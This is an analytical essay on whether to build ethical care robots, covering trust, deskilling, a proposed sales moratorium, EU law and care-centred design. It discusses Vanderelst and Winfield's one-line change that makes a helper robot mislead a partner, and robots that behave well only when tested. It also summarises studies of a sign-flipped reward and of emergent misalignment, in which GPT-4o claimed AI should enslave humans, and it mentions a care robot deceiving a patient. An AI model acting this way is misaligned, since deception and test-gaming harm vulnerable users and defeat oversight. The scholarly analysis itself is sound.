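Formosa and Ryan find the contrast between trust and reliance too sharp. They distinguish the trust we place in things and strangers, which depends on predictability, from the trust we place in people because we understand why they act. They think a robot could earn both. If a robot acts on principles, we can understand why it acts, and there is evidence that people treat robots as responsible for their actions even when the robots clearly are not. If people blame robots, they can presumably feel betrayed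 by them too, and this seems more likely with a talking companion than with a car.

Yet Formosa and Ryan do not count trust as a reason for building AMAs, because moral abilities could also reduce it. An ordinary bomb explodes unless it is faulty, but a weapon with ethical constraints might not explode if it detected a child, so it is harder to predict. A care robot might deceive a patient with dementia for her own good, to get her to take her medicine. Sison and Redín call the argument from trust ambivalent and weak for this reason.

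Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also accuse machine ethicists of inconsistency for saying that robots need morals because nobody can predict what complex robots will do, and then asking the public to trust those same robots. This charge fails because, as Rosas points out, the worry is about the unpredictability of a capable robot without moral guidance, and the guidance is meant to reduce it. The makers of EthEl cannot know which patient will refuse which tablet, but they can say how much expected harm will lead the robot to e-mail the doctor. A patient who does not know the rule will still find the robot unpredictable, so this reply works only if somebody explains the rule to the people who live with the robot.

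Winfield suggests that an older person should be able to ask a care robot why it just did something and get a plain answer. If the robot is an AMA, she should also be able to ask what it would do if she fell or forgot her medicine. Over time she would learn what to expect and might come to trust it. Winfield doubts that this trust would have much to do with the robot's ethics, and notes that nobody will know without field trials. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) considers how people could challenge a machine's moral decision, which is difficult because the theory people appeal to varies with the context.

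The evidence on what people want is limited and mixed. Poulsen reports a study with 102 participants that found a care robot acceptable and usable when it adapted to its user's values, but the critics themselves distinguish between whether people accept a robot and whether it is acceptable. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, 16 participants (19%) raised concerns about robots handling moral questions. They asked whose morality the robot would follow, and some said that nobody should make moral decisions without being able to answer for them. One participant wanted a robot to understand right and wrong well enough to stop people using it to hurt others, but also asked what right and wrong were. For some people, a robot's moral abilities are an additional worry. The argument from trust gives no good reason for or against building AMAs.

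### Would robots reason better than people?

The boldest claim on the list is that machines could be morally better than we are. The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few people live as moral saints but that a robot could. The philosopher Eric Dietrich went further and proposed that humans, whom he considers immoral by nature, should leave the planet to machines. Others make the more modest claim that a robot would be impartial, consistent and tireless.

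Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that "better" needs a standard. Anyone who says that machines will know more moral truths than we do must assume that such truths exist, independent of what anybody thinks or wants, and that we can discover them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. If a machine did discover a moral truth that nobody had noticed, we would have to trust that it was right. Consistency doesn't help without a standard, because a robot with a bad principle would apply it to every patient.

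This objection is strong against Dietrich but weak against nearly everyone else. In Formosa and Ryan's crash example, a human driver would act on instinct while the car could take moral considerations into account, and one can prefer the car's response without believing in any special kind of moral truth. Rosas argues that we already share enough, in human rights and democratic law, to give a machine a minimal body of moral knowledge. He thinks that waiting for absolute truths would lead to intolerance sooner than agreement. If doubts about moral truth prevent us from calling a robot's decisions better than ours, they also prevent us from calling them worse. In *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, Herzog (2021) opposes the early use of AMAs but still finds the critics' rebuttal unsatisfactory, because disputed theories about moral truth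 cannot rule out that work on AMAs will improve moral reasoning.

The Andersons' own method limits how much better a machine could be, since ethicists supply both the cases it learns from and the test it is judged by. A robot built this way might do better than a tired carer or a biased relative, but it would be hard to show that it was better than the ethicists. Winfield says that no existing system is in any sense a better moral reasoner than a human, and that one lesson of his experiments with a robot facing a dilemma is that robots do not resolve dilemmas better than people do.

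Sison and Redín would not call what these machines do moral reasoning. They argue that a robot can select the means to a goal, but its designers have chosen the goal, and a moral agent must be able to choose its own ends across the whole of life. This objection is decisive on their Aristotelian view, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the robot will respond properly when someone refuses a tablet.

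#### Emotion

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins note that some philosophers consider emotion necessary for moral judgement. If they are right, a robot without emotions is at a disadvantage, and no one is close to building a robot that has them. The Andersons argue instead that because people often behave badly when carried away by their feelings, a robot is better off following a principle, provided it can recognise the feelings of the people around it. Formosa and Ryan add that designers may be able to program something that functions like an emotion, as Ronald Arkin has tried to do with guilt. Sison and Redín doubt that guilt could function in an agent that does not feel it.

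Neither side settles the question, and the answer probably depends on the task. EthEl can decide about a tablet from estimates of harm and benefit, but in Scheutz's case of the patient in pain, it is much less clear what a programmer could substitute for a carer's empathy.

#### Moral deskilling

If robots did reason better, we might hand our moral decisions over to them and get worse at making our own. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins connect it with Aristotle's view that people need to practise moral judgement to live well. On this view, losing that practice would be bad for us even if the robots always decided correctly.

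Poulsen compares the worry to Socrates's prediction that writing would make people forgetful, which he says nobody has ever shown to be true. He also argues that people will still deal with one another and need their moral judgement to do so. Neely observes that she still does some arithmetic herself even though she owns a calculator. Formosa and Ryan argue that it would be perverse to refuse better decision-makers just so that we could go on making worse decisions ourselves. They think people could keep in practice through relationships, literature and even video games. The Andersons are more hopeful and suggest that well-behaved robots could serve as role models.

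These replies are adequate for moral life as a whole, but not for care. Knowing how hard to press a frail person to take a tablet is a skill that nurses learn through practice. Novels and video games are poor substitutes, and Sison and Redín object that Formosa and Ryan treat every kind of moral practice as equally good for learning such skills. Formosa and Ryan themselves single out care work for caution, because it exercises important moral skills and the people who receive it are vulnerable. Still, the danger of deskilling depends on how many decisions carers hand over to robots, so one robot in a laboratory does not create it.

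Herzog describes a related danger that could arise even if people kept their skills. In what Herzog calls a thought experiment, a "moral calculator" helps its users think through ethical questions, but an early version handles only some kinds of moral argument. Because employers reward speed, users would tend to accept its answers without checking them, and the arguments it could not handle would gradually drop out of use. The thought experiment applies directly to the Andersons' programs, in which a consideration that fits none of the listed duties has no effect on the result.

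### Learning about morality by building it

The last and best-defended reason on the list is that building moral robots would teach us about human morality. Gips hoped that programming ethical theories would reveal their assumptions, and that we might learn to behave better in the process. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason. Psychologists have found that emotions, our evolutionary past and irrelevant features of a situation influence moral judgement, so a machine that runs on a theory will not teach us much about human morality.

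That may be true of human psychology, but Gips was talking about the theories. A programmer who tries to write down a theory soon finds out where it is vague. Some philosophers doubt that morality can be reduced to an algorithm, and Formosa and Ryan think that trying to do it will help to answer whether it can. They also cite the Andersons' claim that MedEthEx learned a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. Perhaps an ethicist could have found it without a computer, but as Formosa and Ryan say, that does not mean anyone would have.

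Winfield also defends the psychological side. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, "what I cannot create, I do not understand", and describes his robots as tests of a theory of how minds work. According to this theory, an agent predicts what will happen by simulating itself and others. He admits that his experiments are very simple and far from an account of human morality.

Sison and Redín grant that we might learn something, but reply that we could learn it in other ways and that knowing what is right does not make people do it. Both points are fair, but research can be worth pursuing even if it is not the only route to knowledge and does not improve anyone's conduct. The proponents have the better argument here, but it only supports research, not selling the robots to care homes, since Winfield can learn what he wants to know from a few robots in a laboratory.

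### The moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would let that research continue. They ask for a moratorium on selling "robots claiming to have ethical reasoning skills", to protect consumers and the rest of society while academics study the subject. Much of their concern is about the word "moral". They fear that it leads people to believe that a robot cares about them or has feelings, which may help sales but draws the buyer into a one-sided and deceptive relationship. They say that makers who want a machine that does not hurt people should call it a safe robot.

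That complaint would justify a rule about advertising more readily than a ban on the product. A company could sell EthEl as a medication reminder without using the word "moral", and EthEl would still be a robot that weighs duties. A company could also put the word on the box of an ordinary talking toy. As worded, the moratorium seems to cover the toy but might not cover EthEl.

A 2020 commentary in the same journal as the original article objects to the ban and argues for a presumption in favour of allowing sales. If buyers are likely to be misled, the state has milder remedies than prohibition. Self-help books also lead some people to stake their happiness on bad advice, and they remain legal. A ban that protects willing and well-informed buyers from their own choices is paternalistic, and it restricts what people may do for a living. The breathalyser case doesn't support a ban either, because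 it is far from obvious that such locks should be illegal. On deskilling, the commentary argues that the machines with the best claim to reason well would be those that set out their reasoning, and people would still have to examine it, much as the public argues with philosophy professors.

These objections expose a gap in the argument. Showing that seven reasons for building moral robots fail does not justify banning their sale, which would require evidence of harm. However, the charge of paternalism is weaker for care robots than for most products. The person who lives with the robot may have dementia, and often a family or nursing home bought it. In those cases, a rule that protects the resident does not override the resident's own choice.

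Herzog may also offer better reasons for delay than van Wynsberghe and Robbins do. He sees no direct threat in research but warns against using immature systems commercially. He fears the narrowing of moral thought, and also that powerful people would buy "moral replicas", assistants that make decisions by their owner's values. A chief executive with enough of these could run every branch of a company without facing objections from managers.

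In Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield responded that the moratorium seemed premature because commercial development "has not started at all". In 2019 he knew of no explicit ethical agent in real-world use, only a handful of laboratory prototypes built to test ideas. If such machines ever became practical, he would want a public consultation before anyone used them, and then stricter oversight than other robots receive.

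## Vanderelst and Winfield: turning an ethical robot into an aggressive one

Winfield's doubts about using ethical robots in the real world come from shell-game experiments he ran with the roboticist Dieter Vanderelst. The two had to change only one line of a helpful robot's program to turn it against its partner.

### The Ethical Layer

Their robot used an Ethical Layer, an addition to a robot's ordinary controller that predicts the outcome of each possible action and checks that outcome against ethical rules. Most controllers already work in layers. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), a later paper by Bremner, Dennis, Winfield and colleagues, describes three. The top layer sets a goal, such as bringing a glass of wine. The middle layer divides the goal into tasks, such as going to the kitchen, and the bottom layer turns each task into movements.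 In that paper's design, the Ethical Layer sits between the middle and bottom layers, so it can stop the robot from setting off for the kitchen.

The layer has a generation module that lists the actions open to the robot, a prediction module that simulates each one, and an evaluation module that scores the predicted outcomes. The layer can then block an action or force the robot to take one. Winfield had already used the same idea in a robot that tried to keep others out of danger.

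### The shell game

Vanderelst and Winfield begin with an imaginary case. You are playing a shell game against a swindler, who hides a ball under one of several cups and takes your money if you pick the wrong one. Your robot assistant, Walter, has X-ray vision, so he can point to the right cup.

In the laboratory version, two Nao robots, each 60 cm tall, shared an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. A red Nao stood in for the human player and a blue one was the helper. Two marked spots on the floor served as response buttons, and a robot pressed one by walking onto it. One button was correct and the other carried a penalty. The experimenters gave the helper this information and chose which button the "human" would walk towards. The helper started between the buttons and had five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button.

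About once a second, the Ethical Layer worked through these steps:

- It compared the direction in which the human was moving with the direction of each button, and took the closer match as the human's goal.
- For each of the five actions, it extended the paths of both robots at their estimated speeds. If the paths came within half a metre of each other, it predicted that both robots would stop there, because both had collision avoidance.
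- If the action was to point at a button, it assumed that the human would drop any other plan and go to that button.
- It scored where each robot would end up and compared the five actions.

Four overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on the robots' helmets, so the helper did not have to detect any of this with its own sensors. A desktop computer controlled both robots over WiFi.

### The score and the line that changes it

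The evaluation module gives each robot a score q for each predicted outcome:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(d − t)))

Here d is the distance in metres between the robot's final position and the wrong button. The constant b, set to 10, controls how steeply the score rises with distance. The constant t, set to 0.25, is the distance at which the score reaches one half. A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08. A robot half a metre away scores 0.92, and one a full metre away scores 0.999.

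The helper's behaviour depends on which score it maximises. The ethical version maximises the human's score and ignores its own. The competitive version maximises its own score, and the aggressive version maximises the negative of the human's score.

Suppose the buttons are two metres apart, the helper stands halfway between them and the human is heading for the wrong one. Suppose also that the helper would reach either button before the human. The five actions then score as follows.

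| Helper's action | Human's score (ethical) | Helper's score (competitive) | Human's score, negated (aggressive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.08 | 0.999 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the correct button | 0.08 | 1.000 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the wrong button | 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.92 |
| Point to the correct button | 1.000 | 0.999 | −1.000 |
| Point to the wrong button | 0.08 | 0.999 | −0.08 |

The layer forces the robot to take the highest-scoring action if the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.2. In this example, the ethical helper points to the correct button, and the competitive helper walks to it. For the aggressive helper, three actions tie, including doing nothing.

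The real robots behaved in the same way. When the human headed for the wrong button, the ethical helper waved its arms to point out the correct one, and the human changed course. It did nothing if the human was already heading for the correct button. The competitive helper went to the correct button every time and blocked the human's path if the human was going there too. The aggressive helper left the human alone when the human was about to lose, but when the human was about to win, it pointed to the wrong button, and the human turned round and lost. Vanderelst and Winfield show three runs of each situation, all with the same code apart from that one line.

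The score is crude even in its ethical form, because it measures only how far someone is from the wrong button. A human whose way to the correct button is blocked still scores close to 1, although she can no longer win. Stopping her half a metre from the wrong button scores 0.92, so the ethical helper would rate that almost as highly as showing her the correct button.

### What the experiment can support

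No person took part, and the red robot could not become suspicious. The prediction module assumed that the human would always follow the helper's pointing, and the experimenters had programmed the red robot to do so. The aggressive helper's success therefore does not show whether it could fool a person, who might stop trusting it after losing once. Some people who live with care robots might go on trusting it, such as a resident with dementia who does not remember the last game, but testing this would require a different experiment.

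Vanderelst and Winfield wrote the robot's program and edited it themselves, so they did not have to break into the robot. The experiment shows that someone who already has access to the code needs to do very little work to make an ethical robot aggressive, but it does not measure how hard it is to get that access.

Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising" and rest their case on a more general argument. To help you, a robot must be able to predict what you will do and know what you want, and it needs the same abilities to harm you effectively. Better ethical robots will need to know more about people's weaknesses, preferences and emotions, which gives a dishonest programmer more to exploit. In the wine example, a robot that can tell when three glasses have impaired its user's judgement could hold back the fourth, but it could also choose that moment to offer an expensive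 subscription.

The argument does not depend on simulation or numerical scores. If someone made the Andersons' eldercare robot carry out its lowest-ranked action instead of its highest, the robot would pick the worst action by the ethicists' own standard.

### Makers, settings and hackers

Vanderelst and Winfield discuss three ways in which this could happen outside a laboratory: dishonest makers, adjustable settings and hacking.

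A dishonest maker might build in unethical behaviour, much subtler than pointing to the wrong button, to make money from naive or vulnerable users. Vanderelst and Winfield compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015 and see no technical remedy. Makers do have a reputation to lose, and ethical standards may also encourage good conduct. But testing might not reveal the unethical behaviour. Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested and cut its emissions only then. A robot could similarly give a panel of ethicists all the right answers and behave differently in someone's home.

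Adjustable settings are a risk because a user or a support engineer could make the robot behave unethically, by mistake or on purpose. Vanderelst and Winfield would prevent this by fixing the ethics in the code so that neither can change them. But one reason for giving care robots ethical principles is to let them adapt to the person they look after, and fixed ethics would limit this. Formosa and Ryan leave open whether users, manufacturers or regulators should choose a robot's ethical settings.

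In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Adam Poulsen suggests a compromise. In his example, an impatient user can take over the steering and speed of an autonomous wheelchair but can't change its safety limit, which locks the user out if the chair is about to hit someone. This works for a wheelchair because a sensor can detect an imminent collision. It would be harder to set a limit on how often a robot may press someone to take a tablet.

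Vanderelst and Winfield consider hacking the most serious risk, because hard-coding the ethics does not prevent it. They imagine an attacker who changes the ethics settings of a fleet of driverless cars and turns the cars into weapons. Encrypting the rules and making the robot confirm with a secure server that its rules are genuine would both help, but neither would stop an attacker prepared to steal the keys.

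The two versions of Vanderelst and Winfield's paper differ on what the robot should do if the server cannot confirm the rules. In the 2016 preprint, the robot shuts down, while in the published 2018 paper it switches off only its ethics and keeps running. In a home with an unreliable internet connection, a medication robot that follows the preprint could shut down and fail to remind a patient to take a tablet. One that follows the published paper could nag or report a patient whose refusal it should have respected, and an attacker could cause this just by cutting the connection.

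### Winfield's change of mind

Winfield has changed his mind about ethical robots more than once. In *Ethical robots* (Robohub, 2013), he recalls writing two years earlier that robots cannot be ethical. After a "slow conversion from sceptic to believer", for which he thanks his collaborator Michael Fisher, he had come to think that roboticists should try to build ethical robots.

The shell game did not change Winfield's view at first. In an August 2016 Robohub post about the experiment, he still held that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks. He thought there might be no choice but to build ethics into driverless cars. To make a robot's ethics impossible to hack, he proposed a server that would issue each robot a cryptographic "ticket" to switch its ethics on. The preprint, from the same year, also favours ethical robots.

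By February 2018 Winfield was no longer sure. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), he wrote that even strong governance left risks great enough to raise very serious doubts about ethical decision-making in safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. The published paper reaches the same conclusion. It reports the same experiments as the preprint but adds a discussion of makers, settings and hackers. Vanderelst and Winfield had lost confidence that laws would be enough to stop people from corrupting ethical robots because they had thought harder about who might do it, not because they had new evidence that the robots were easier to corrupt.

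The later conclusion is also narrower than the title of Winfield's post suggests, because it concerns only robots in real-world use whose mistakes could injure people. It probably covers a robot that decides whether to report a missed tablet, but not one that plays Chinese chess with residents. It also doesn't cover research, which Winfield continued.

Poulsen says in the joint reply that the possibility of misuse does not justify stopping research on moral machines. In the same reply, Erica Neely says that people can misuse almost anything, since even a heavy object is dangerous if someone drops it out of a window. Both were answering van Wynsberghe and Robbins, and their remarks do little to answer Vanderelst and Winfield, who do not ask anyone to stop the research. Neely's comparison also leaves out what worries Vanderelst and Winfield, which is that an ethical robot, unlike a heavy object,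 has information about where its owner is most easily hurt.

Formosa and Ryan answer nine objections to moral machines in their defence, but corruption is not one of them.

### Are robots with explicit ethics easier to corrupt?

Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can attack any robot and that every robot needs good governance. Their case against explicit ethics therefore depends on the claim that it makes a robot "uniquely vulnerable". They argue that turning an ordinary driverless car into a weapon would take an attacker a lot of work, whereas an explicitly ethical car has a small set of rules that govern everything it does. In Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield calls the few lines that hold those rules a "single point of vulnerability". He is also concerned there about how dangerous the robot would be once someone had changed the rules.

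The experiment does not test whether explicit ethics makes a robot easier to corrupt, because Vanderelst and Winfield did not try to corrupt a robot without an Ethical Layer. Both Naos also had ordinary collision avoidance, a safety feature of the kind found in implicit ethical agents, which stopped them half a metre from each other. A programmer who reversed it would have a robot that walked into people, and the change might be just as small as the one to the Ethical Layer. Any machine that steers towards a goal has a similar weakness. For example, someone can misuse a delivery robot by giving it a false address, without changing its ethics.

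An attacker could also produce the aggressive robot without changing the Ethical Layer. The helper relies on the experimenters to tell it which button is correct. If someone gives it the wrong answer, the unaltered helper will point to the wrong button when the human heads for the correct one, and do nothing when the human heads for the wrong one. The aggressive robot behaves the same way. Encrypting the ethical rules would not prevent this attack.

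Designers may find this harder to guard against as robots come to rely on learned perception. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) starts from the earlier work on Ethical Layers and proposes an ethical controller for robots that handle objects. It aims to combine perception learned from data with symbolic rules that people can read. Even if those rules were sound, an error in the learned perception could lead the robot to apply them to false information about the room.

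Still, a reversed Ethical Layer could do more damage than reversed collision avoidance, because it contains predictions about people and a measure of what is good for them, and it can overrule the rest of the controller. How much control it needs depends on the design. Some early proposals let the ethical layer only veto actions that the controller had suggested. Reversing such a layer would let harmful suggestions through and block good ones, but the layer could not generate harmful actions itself.

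Bremner and colleagues argue that a veto is not enough, because a robot must sometimes act to prevent harm without being told to. They therefore added a planner that produces new actions when the controller's suggestions would leave a human in danger. The planner makes the robot more helpful when it works properly, but also more dangerous if it is corrupted. A designer worried about corruption could allow a care robot to start only a short list of actions on its own, such as calling a nurse, and let the ethical layer only veto the rest.

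Explicit ethics can also protect a robot against some attackers. The argument from corruption assumes that the attacker can rewrite the program, but many people who misuse a robot can only give it orders. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics* (2019), describe a robot by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz that declines an instruction if it determines that obeying would harm it. A care robot that applied the same test to its user's safety could refuse a visitor's order to hide the telephone, which a robot without the test would obey.

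### A separate module is easier to inspect

Putting a robot's ethics in a separate layer makes them easier for both inspectors and attackers to find. Bremner and colleagues argue for a separate layer partly because engineers can check it independently of the rest of the controller. They also replaced the single numerical score of the earlier robots, which was hard for people to understand and hard to check with software, with explicit rules in a fixed order of priority. To demonstrate the layer, they used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own survival, though they do not recommend these laws as a real code of ethics.

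They tested the rules by model checking, in which a program goes through every combination of inputs and looks for a case that breaks a stated requirement. With two possible tasks, there were 1,192 states, and checking each of the three laws took less than a minute. With three tasks, there were about 1.7 million states, and each law took between 64 and 76 hours. To make the three-task check feasible, the team had to rule out some combinations that should not occur in the real world. They had stopped an earlier attempt without those restrictions after it ran for a week without finishing.

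A check of this kind would expose a reversed rule before the robot left the factory, for example by showing that the robot sometimes picks a task that puts the human in more danger than another available task. But it cannot show that the robot's information is correct, so it would pass the shell-game helper that had the buttons the wrong way round. It also does not protect a robot that someone alters after the check, unless something compares the running program with the approved one. This comparison is much simpler for a short list of rules than for an entire controller.

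The layer also keeps a log, which Bremner and colleagues call an ethical black box after the flight recorders in aircraft. It records the information the robot held, the actions it evaluated, the score of each action and the rule that determined the choice. If a robot had misdirected someone, an investigator could use the log to check whether the rules or the information were at fault, provided that the attacker had not altered the log as well.

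### Values learned in training

Robots that run on large language models have no short list of ethical rules for anyone to reverse, because developers shape their behaviour through training. Experience with language models suggests that these robots are no harder to corrupt than robots with explicit rules.

One accident closely resembles the shell game. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were using people's ratings to train a language model when a coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward. The model learned to produce the text that people rated lowest. Because the raters had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote little else, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep at the time and fixed the error once they noticed it.

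Later work found that an AI model can become harmful without anyone reversing its goal. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, none of which concerned ethics. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of selected questions unrelated to code, and sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans. It did not behave this way when the training examples made clear that the user had asked for insecure code for a class.

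Neither case involved a robot, and both changes required further training, which takes more work than editing a line of code, so explicit rules are probably easier to reverse. But an inspector can read explicit rules and see a misplaced minus sign, whereas nobody can find a change in a language model's values by reading its billions of parameters. A buyer worried about corruption therefore has no clear reason to prefer a robot without explicit ethics if its behaviour comes from a language model.

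### Standards and laws in 2026

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering cannot guarantee the security of ethical robots and that responsibility always lies with people. In 2018 they cited BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots, and standards that the engineering association IEEE was still drafting. They also mentioned weapons and product liability laws, but knew of no binding code of conduct for robotics.

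IEEE approved IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, in 2021, and the British Standards Institution published a new edition of BS 8611 in 2023. Both remain voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

The larger change is in European Union law, which now addresses each of the three risks to some extent:

- The AI Act deals with some dishonest makers. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm.
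- The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires makers to protect software that is critical to safety against both accidental and deliberate corruption. That covers a careless engineer as well as a hacker.
- The Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since September 2026. Its main security requirements follow in December 2027.
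- A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes clear that software counts as a product. A person injured by a robot with defective software can therefore claim compensation from its maker.

None of these laws has special rules for robots that reason about ethics, so they treat a reversed Ethical Layer like any other safety software that someone has tampered with. That is reasonable if explicit ethics is one weak point among several, but if Vanderelst and Winfield are right that it is a unique one, robots that use it need stricter rules than others.

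Winfield and colleagues propose that every robot first go through an ethical risk assessment of the kind set out in BS 8611. For an explicitly ethical robot, a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of civil society would also examine its ethical rules, or the training cases if it had learned them. The robot would log each ethical decision, and people would review all of them during a probationary period. After that, investigators would look only at accidents and near misses. Winfield and colleagues do not consider this urgent, because they do not expect explicitly ethical machines soon. They also say it is "by no means clear" that anyone should build them.

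The panel could catch a badly chosen rule, and the probationary period would make it harder for a maker to hide a dishonest one. Neither would do much to stop a hacker who waited until probation ended. The reviewers would also need a way to select decisions, since a layer that chooses an action once a second makes more than 86,000 choices a day. They could perhaps look only at the times when the layer overruled the ordinary controller. In a private home, those would include the times when the robot questioned a drink or reported a refused tablet, so the reviewers would learn a good deal about the person who lives with it.

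## Van Wynsberghe's alternative: putting ethics into the design of care robots

Van Wynsberghe would consider ethics before anyone has settled what a robot can do, whereas a panel that reviews a robot's logged decisions checks its ethics after it has been built. In her doctoral thesis, *Designing robots with care* (2012), she wrote that several scholars had called for a framework for evaluating care robots but that none had presented one. She granted that care seems better with a human present than with a machine, but pointed out that human carers cannot work around the clock and that some abuse their patients. She wanted to know how designers could make robots that support good care, and did not set out to defend or oppose care robots in general.

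### Value-sensitive design

Van Wynsberghe's method adapts value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed for computer systems. Designers who use value-sensitive design treat the values of the people affected as requirements from the start. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* (Kozlovski, 2022) describes three kinds of investigation, which designers can repeat as they learn more. In the conceptual investigation, they identify who will use the product or be affected by it, and analyse the values at stake. In the empirical investigation, they interview people, run surveys and test prototypes. In the technical investigation, they find out what the technology can do and which values each feature would promote.

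For example, patients want their hospital records to stay confidential, while doctors need to open them quickly. Friedman would prefer that a design team first look for a design that does reasonably well on both, instead of deciding which matters more and sacrificing the other.

Critics of value-sensitive design complain that it lacks an ethical theory. Designers can use it to find out what people value, but it gives them no basis for deciding which of those values deserve promoting. Van Wynsberghe (2016), in *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, presents care-centred value-sensitive design (CCVSD) as one answer. CCVSD takes its values from the ethics of care, which approaches moral problems through the relationships, roles and responsibilities of the people involved. She accepts that others could use a theory of duties or consequences instead.

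### Five components and four moral elements

An ethicist or designer who uses CCVSD describes a robot's place in care under five headings:

- **Context:** a hospital (and which ward), a nursing home or a private home.
- **Practice:** the care activity, such as lifting, bathing, feeding or fetching.
- **Actors:** the people and machines involved, for example a nurse, a patient and a robot, or a patient and a robot alone.
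- **Type of robot:** whether it assists a person, enables a person to do more, or replaces one.
- **Moral elements:** how attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness appear in the practice.

The moral elements come from the political theorist Joan Tronto, who matched one to each phase of care. Attentiveness means noticing that someone has a need. Responsibility means taking it on oneself to see that the need is met. Competence means meeting it well, and for Tronto good intentions do not excuse bad care. Responsiveness, which van Wynsberghe also calls reciprocity, requires that the person receiving care be able to show whether it is working and so guide the carer.

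These words are too abstract to design with until someone describes how they apply to a particular activity. Van Wynsberghe does this for bathing in *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, the slides for a talk. A nurse gives the patient privacy by drawing the curtain, builds trust by talking to the patient, and shows competence through the temperature of the water and the force of the washing. An engineer working only from the specification "wash the patient" would miss most of this.

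Van Wynsberghe limits CCVSD to care practices, so it does not cover every social robot. A care practice must respond to somebody's need and involve a carer and a receiver who interact intentionally. She gives the example of a bartending robot, which meets no need because people need water but only want beer. By that test, the method would not cover a robot that fetches a fourth glass of wine, unless an evening drink is part of what this person needs to live well. She does not specify a theory of well-being, so a designer could argue either way.

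Under the requirement of intentional interaction, a cow that walks up to a milking robot takes part in a care practice, but a baby or a patient in a coma does not, because neither can knowingly tell the carer what they need. Van Wynsberghe stresses that both still deserve care. But the requirement also seems to exclude some people with advanced dementia from her method for designing care robots, even though people with dementia are among the main users of robots such as Paro.

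### Two machines for lifting a patient

Van Wynsberghe's main worked example is lifting a patient out of bed in a nursing home. *Designing Robots for Care* (2013) draws on engineering papers about two Japanese machines, RI-MAN, a robot that lifts a person by itself, and HAL, a powered suit that the nurse wears and that takes some of the patient's weight. The slides compare both with the mechanical lift that nurses already operate by remote control.

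| Element | Mechanical lift | RI-MAN | HAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | The nurse watches the remote control, and the patient hangs too high for eye contact | Passes to the robot | Nurse and patient share it |
| Responsibility | Nurse and lift share it | Passes to the robot | Nurse and suit share it |
| Competence | The lift controls angle, speed and duration but has no social skill | Passes to the robot | Nurse and suit share it |
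| Responsiveness | The nurse is there to judge whether and when the lift is complete | Passes to the robot | Nurse and patient share it |

Van Wynsberghe prefers HAL for hospitals and nursing homes because patients are vulnerable while being lifted, and a nurse who handles the lift well earns their trust. Patients who trust their nurses are more likely to be honest about their symptoms and to take their medication. With RI-MAN, the patient learns to trust a machine, and van Wynsberghe asks whether that patient will trust the nurse later. She is more open to RI-MAN in a private home.

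The description of lifting is convincing. *The Interactive Enactment of Care Technologies* (Hornecker, Bischof and colleagues, 2020), a study of how care-home staff move residents with lifting machines, also found that this seemingly functional task is complex. The claim about later trust is a prediction, though, and is phrased as a question in the slides. Much of the difference between the two machines also comes from where the nurse is. A nurse could stand beside RI-MAN, hold the patient's hand and perhaps make more eye contact than one who is concentrating on carrying someone in a powered suit. That would depend on the nursing home, which might well buy RI-MAN so that the nurse can work elsewhere.

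### The six steps and the "wee-bot"

The lifting example is an evaluation of existing machines. In *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots*, Van Wynsberghe (2013) applied the approach to a new robot, starting from the first idea. The robot would collect urine from children undergoing chemotherapy so that the hospital could test the urine for toxins from the drugs. The toxins can pass through the skin, and nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing.

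Her 2016 article sets out the method in six steps, which would apply to this task as follows:

1. Visit the ward, read the relevant literature and describe how nurses collect samples now, including what they do badly.
2. Work out who has which role and how the four moral elements appear. Here the nurse is attentive to the child and answers for the sample, but at a risk to the nurse's own health.
3. Describe the robot's capabilities and appearance or, if there is no prototype, decide what they should be.
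4. Describe the practice again with the robot in it, if possible by watching it in use. Each prototype gets its own description.
5. Compare the descriptions. How have roles and human relationships changed, and has each care value gained or lost?
6. Recommend changes to the design, to the way the hospital uses the robot, or to policy.

A team can repeat steps 3 to 6 with each new prototype.

*When Should We Use Care Robots?* describes how the resulting robot, the "wee-bot", would work. It drives itself to the patient's room but enters only after a nurse confirms his or her own presence. It takes the sample from the toilet or a waste bin, never from the patient's body, and brings it to the nurse, who confirms his or her presence again. The nurse then decides whether the robot should carry the sample to the laboratory or analyse it and send the results to the oncologist. The robot handles the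 toxic material, and a human remains responsible for getting the results to the right person.

The wee-bot's ethics consist mainly of two checks that a nurse is present. It has no ethical principles to reason with, so it is an implicit ethical agent in Moor's terms. The checks take up the nurse's time, and nurses originally went without protective clothing because they lacked time. They may still save time overall, since they no longer need the clothing for this task. But a robot that only checks for a nurse cannot make an exception for a teenager who finds the procedure embarrassing and would rather the nurse stayed away.

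### Which parts of care can a robot take over?

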